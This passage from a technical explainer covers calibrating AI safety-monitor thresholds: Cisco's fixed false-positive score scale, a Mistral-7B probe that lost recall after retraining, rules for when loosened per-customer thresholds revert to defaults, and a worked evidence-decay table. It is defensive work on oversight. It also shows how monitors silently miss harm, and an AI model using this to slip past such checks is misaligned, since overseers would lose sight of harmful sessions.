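Cisco addresses the same problem by tying each score to a fixed false-positive rate. In the scheme Berlin published in 2026, a score of 0.30 corresponds to a rate of 1%, and 0.50 to a rate of 0.1%. A customer that blocks requests above 0.50 can therefore keep that setting when Cisco retrains the classifier. Cisco wants to prevent retraining from silently changing that customer's rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200 or 1 in 20,000.

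For every release, Cisco does the following:

1. It scores a sample of benign cases with the new classifier and sorts the results.
2. It estimates a false-positive rate for each score from its rank. The k-th highest of n scores gets a rate of (k − 0.3175) / (n + 0.365), so the third highest of 300 gets 0.89% instead of 1%.
3. It fills in the rates between the observed scores.
4. It converts each rate to its fixed score.

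In the credit-card test mentioned earlier, Berlin fitted the conversion to 59,706 legitimate transactions and measured the false-positive rates on another 139,315.

| Fixed score | Target rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% | 10.053% |
| 0.30 | 1% | 1.023% |
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 0.1005% |
| 0.70 | 0.01% | 0.0093% |

The conversion was accurate, although the last rate is imprecise. But the test used one classifier and split a single dataset at random, so it shows only that the conversion works on similar data. Without a second release or a change in the benign transactions, the test can't show whether the conversion stays accurate in live use.

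The scheme also does not check recall. The classifier caught 83% of the fraud at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but Berlin points out that a classifier that caught hardly any would get the same score scale. Cisco therefore compares recall separately before a release. The reset Mistral-7B probe shows the need for this check, because it caught nearly nine percentage points less harm even though its false-positive rate was back on target.

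A provider could record a local threshold on this scale. Scores between 0.30 and 0.50 rise in proportion to the logarithm of the rate, so the new customer's threshold, with a pooled rate of 0.6%, has a score of

0.30 + 0.20 × log₁₀(1% / 0.6%) ≈ 0.34.

Even if the provider keeps 0.34 after an update and the pooled rate is still 0.6%, the customer's own rate could change, because the new classifier may judge the customer's kind of work differently. The provider should therefore rescore the customer's sessions as well.

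It should not fit a separate scale to the 300 local sessions. Berlin's method assigns a rate of about 0.23% to the highest of 300 scores. The software would still produce thresholds for 0.1% and 0.01%, but only by extending a line beyond the data.

### When to review the calibration

The following procedure is a proposal that combines these findings with the earlier ones on missed harm:

1. Before changing the model, monitor or prompt format, rescore the customer's stored sessions and the central collection of attacks. If either check is impossible, use the new default.
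2. Each week, compare the share of sessions that raise an alarm with the share when the calibration began. Review the calibration if that share doubles or halves over about 2,000 sessions.
3. If the customer adds a product, a new group of users or new agent tools, draw a new sample.
4. If anyone finds a harmful session that the default would have caught, restore the default the same day and investigate afterwards.
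5. If random sampling of sessions without alarms stops, restore the default.
6. On the expiry date, restore the default unless a new sample supports the change.

The return to the default should happen automatically. OpenAI has moved in this direction: when an approved customer's API request doesn't specify a level of access, GPT-6.1 Terra applies the standard safeguards, whereas earlier models applied the least restrictive level available. OpenAI also requires individual members of its security programme to use a hardware key. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that those who don't comply return to standard access and can still use ChatGPT.

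### A worked return to the default

A customer's work can also change gradually, without setting off any of these triggers. The provider can allow for this by counting each old session as a fraction of a session. Suppose it halves the value of local evidence every three months. If d is the fraction that remains, and the pooled evidence still counts as two alarms in 200 sessions, the new customer's estimated false-positive rate at the default is

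(2 + 9d) / (200 + 300d).

The estimated rate starts at 2.2% and moves towards the pool's 1%. The provider repeats the calculation for the looser threshold to decide whether that threshold is still worthwhile. There, the pooled rate is 0.6%, and seven of the 300 sessions raised alarms. The provider applies the same discount to the evidence that all 300 sessions were benign, which slowly raises the estimated share of harmful traffic.

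| Months since the sample | Sessions it counts as | Local weight | Estimated rate at the default | False alarms saved per 1,000 sessions | Cautious break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 0.60 | 2.2% | 5.6 | 45 |
| 1 | 238 | 0.54 | 2.1% | 5.4 | 43 |
| 2 | 189 | 0.49 | 2.0% | 5.3 | 41 |
| 3 | 150 | 0.43 | 1.9% | 5.1 | 39 |
| 6 | 75 | 0.27 | 1.5% | 4.7 | 34 |

The last column is the break-even cost ratio at the 95% bound on added misses. It starts at 45 instead of the earlier 48 because the earlier calculation rounded the saving up to 6.

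The provider considers a miss as bad as 40 false alarms. By that standard, the change passes for two months and fails in the third, so the record expires after three months. If reviewers then judge another 300 random sessions benign, with eight alarms at the default threshold and six at the looser one, the break-even rises to about 50 and the provider can renew the calibration. The provider can count alarms at both thresholds only if it has stored every session's score.

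The three-month half-life is a judgement. A customer whose work changes every few weeks needs a shorter one, while a customer with stable work could have a longer one. Discounting doesn't replace rescoring after a model update, which can make even last week's scores useless.

Tightened thresholds need different treatment. If a provider lowers a customer's threshold after finding misuse and that evidence then expires, returning to the default makes the monitor miss more harm. The provider should therefore require the same evidence and approval for that return as for any other loosening.
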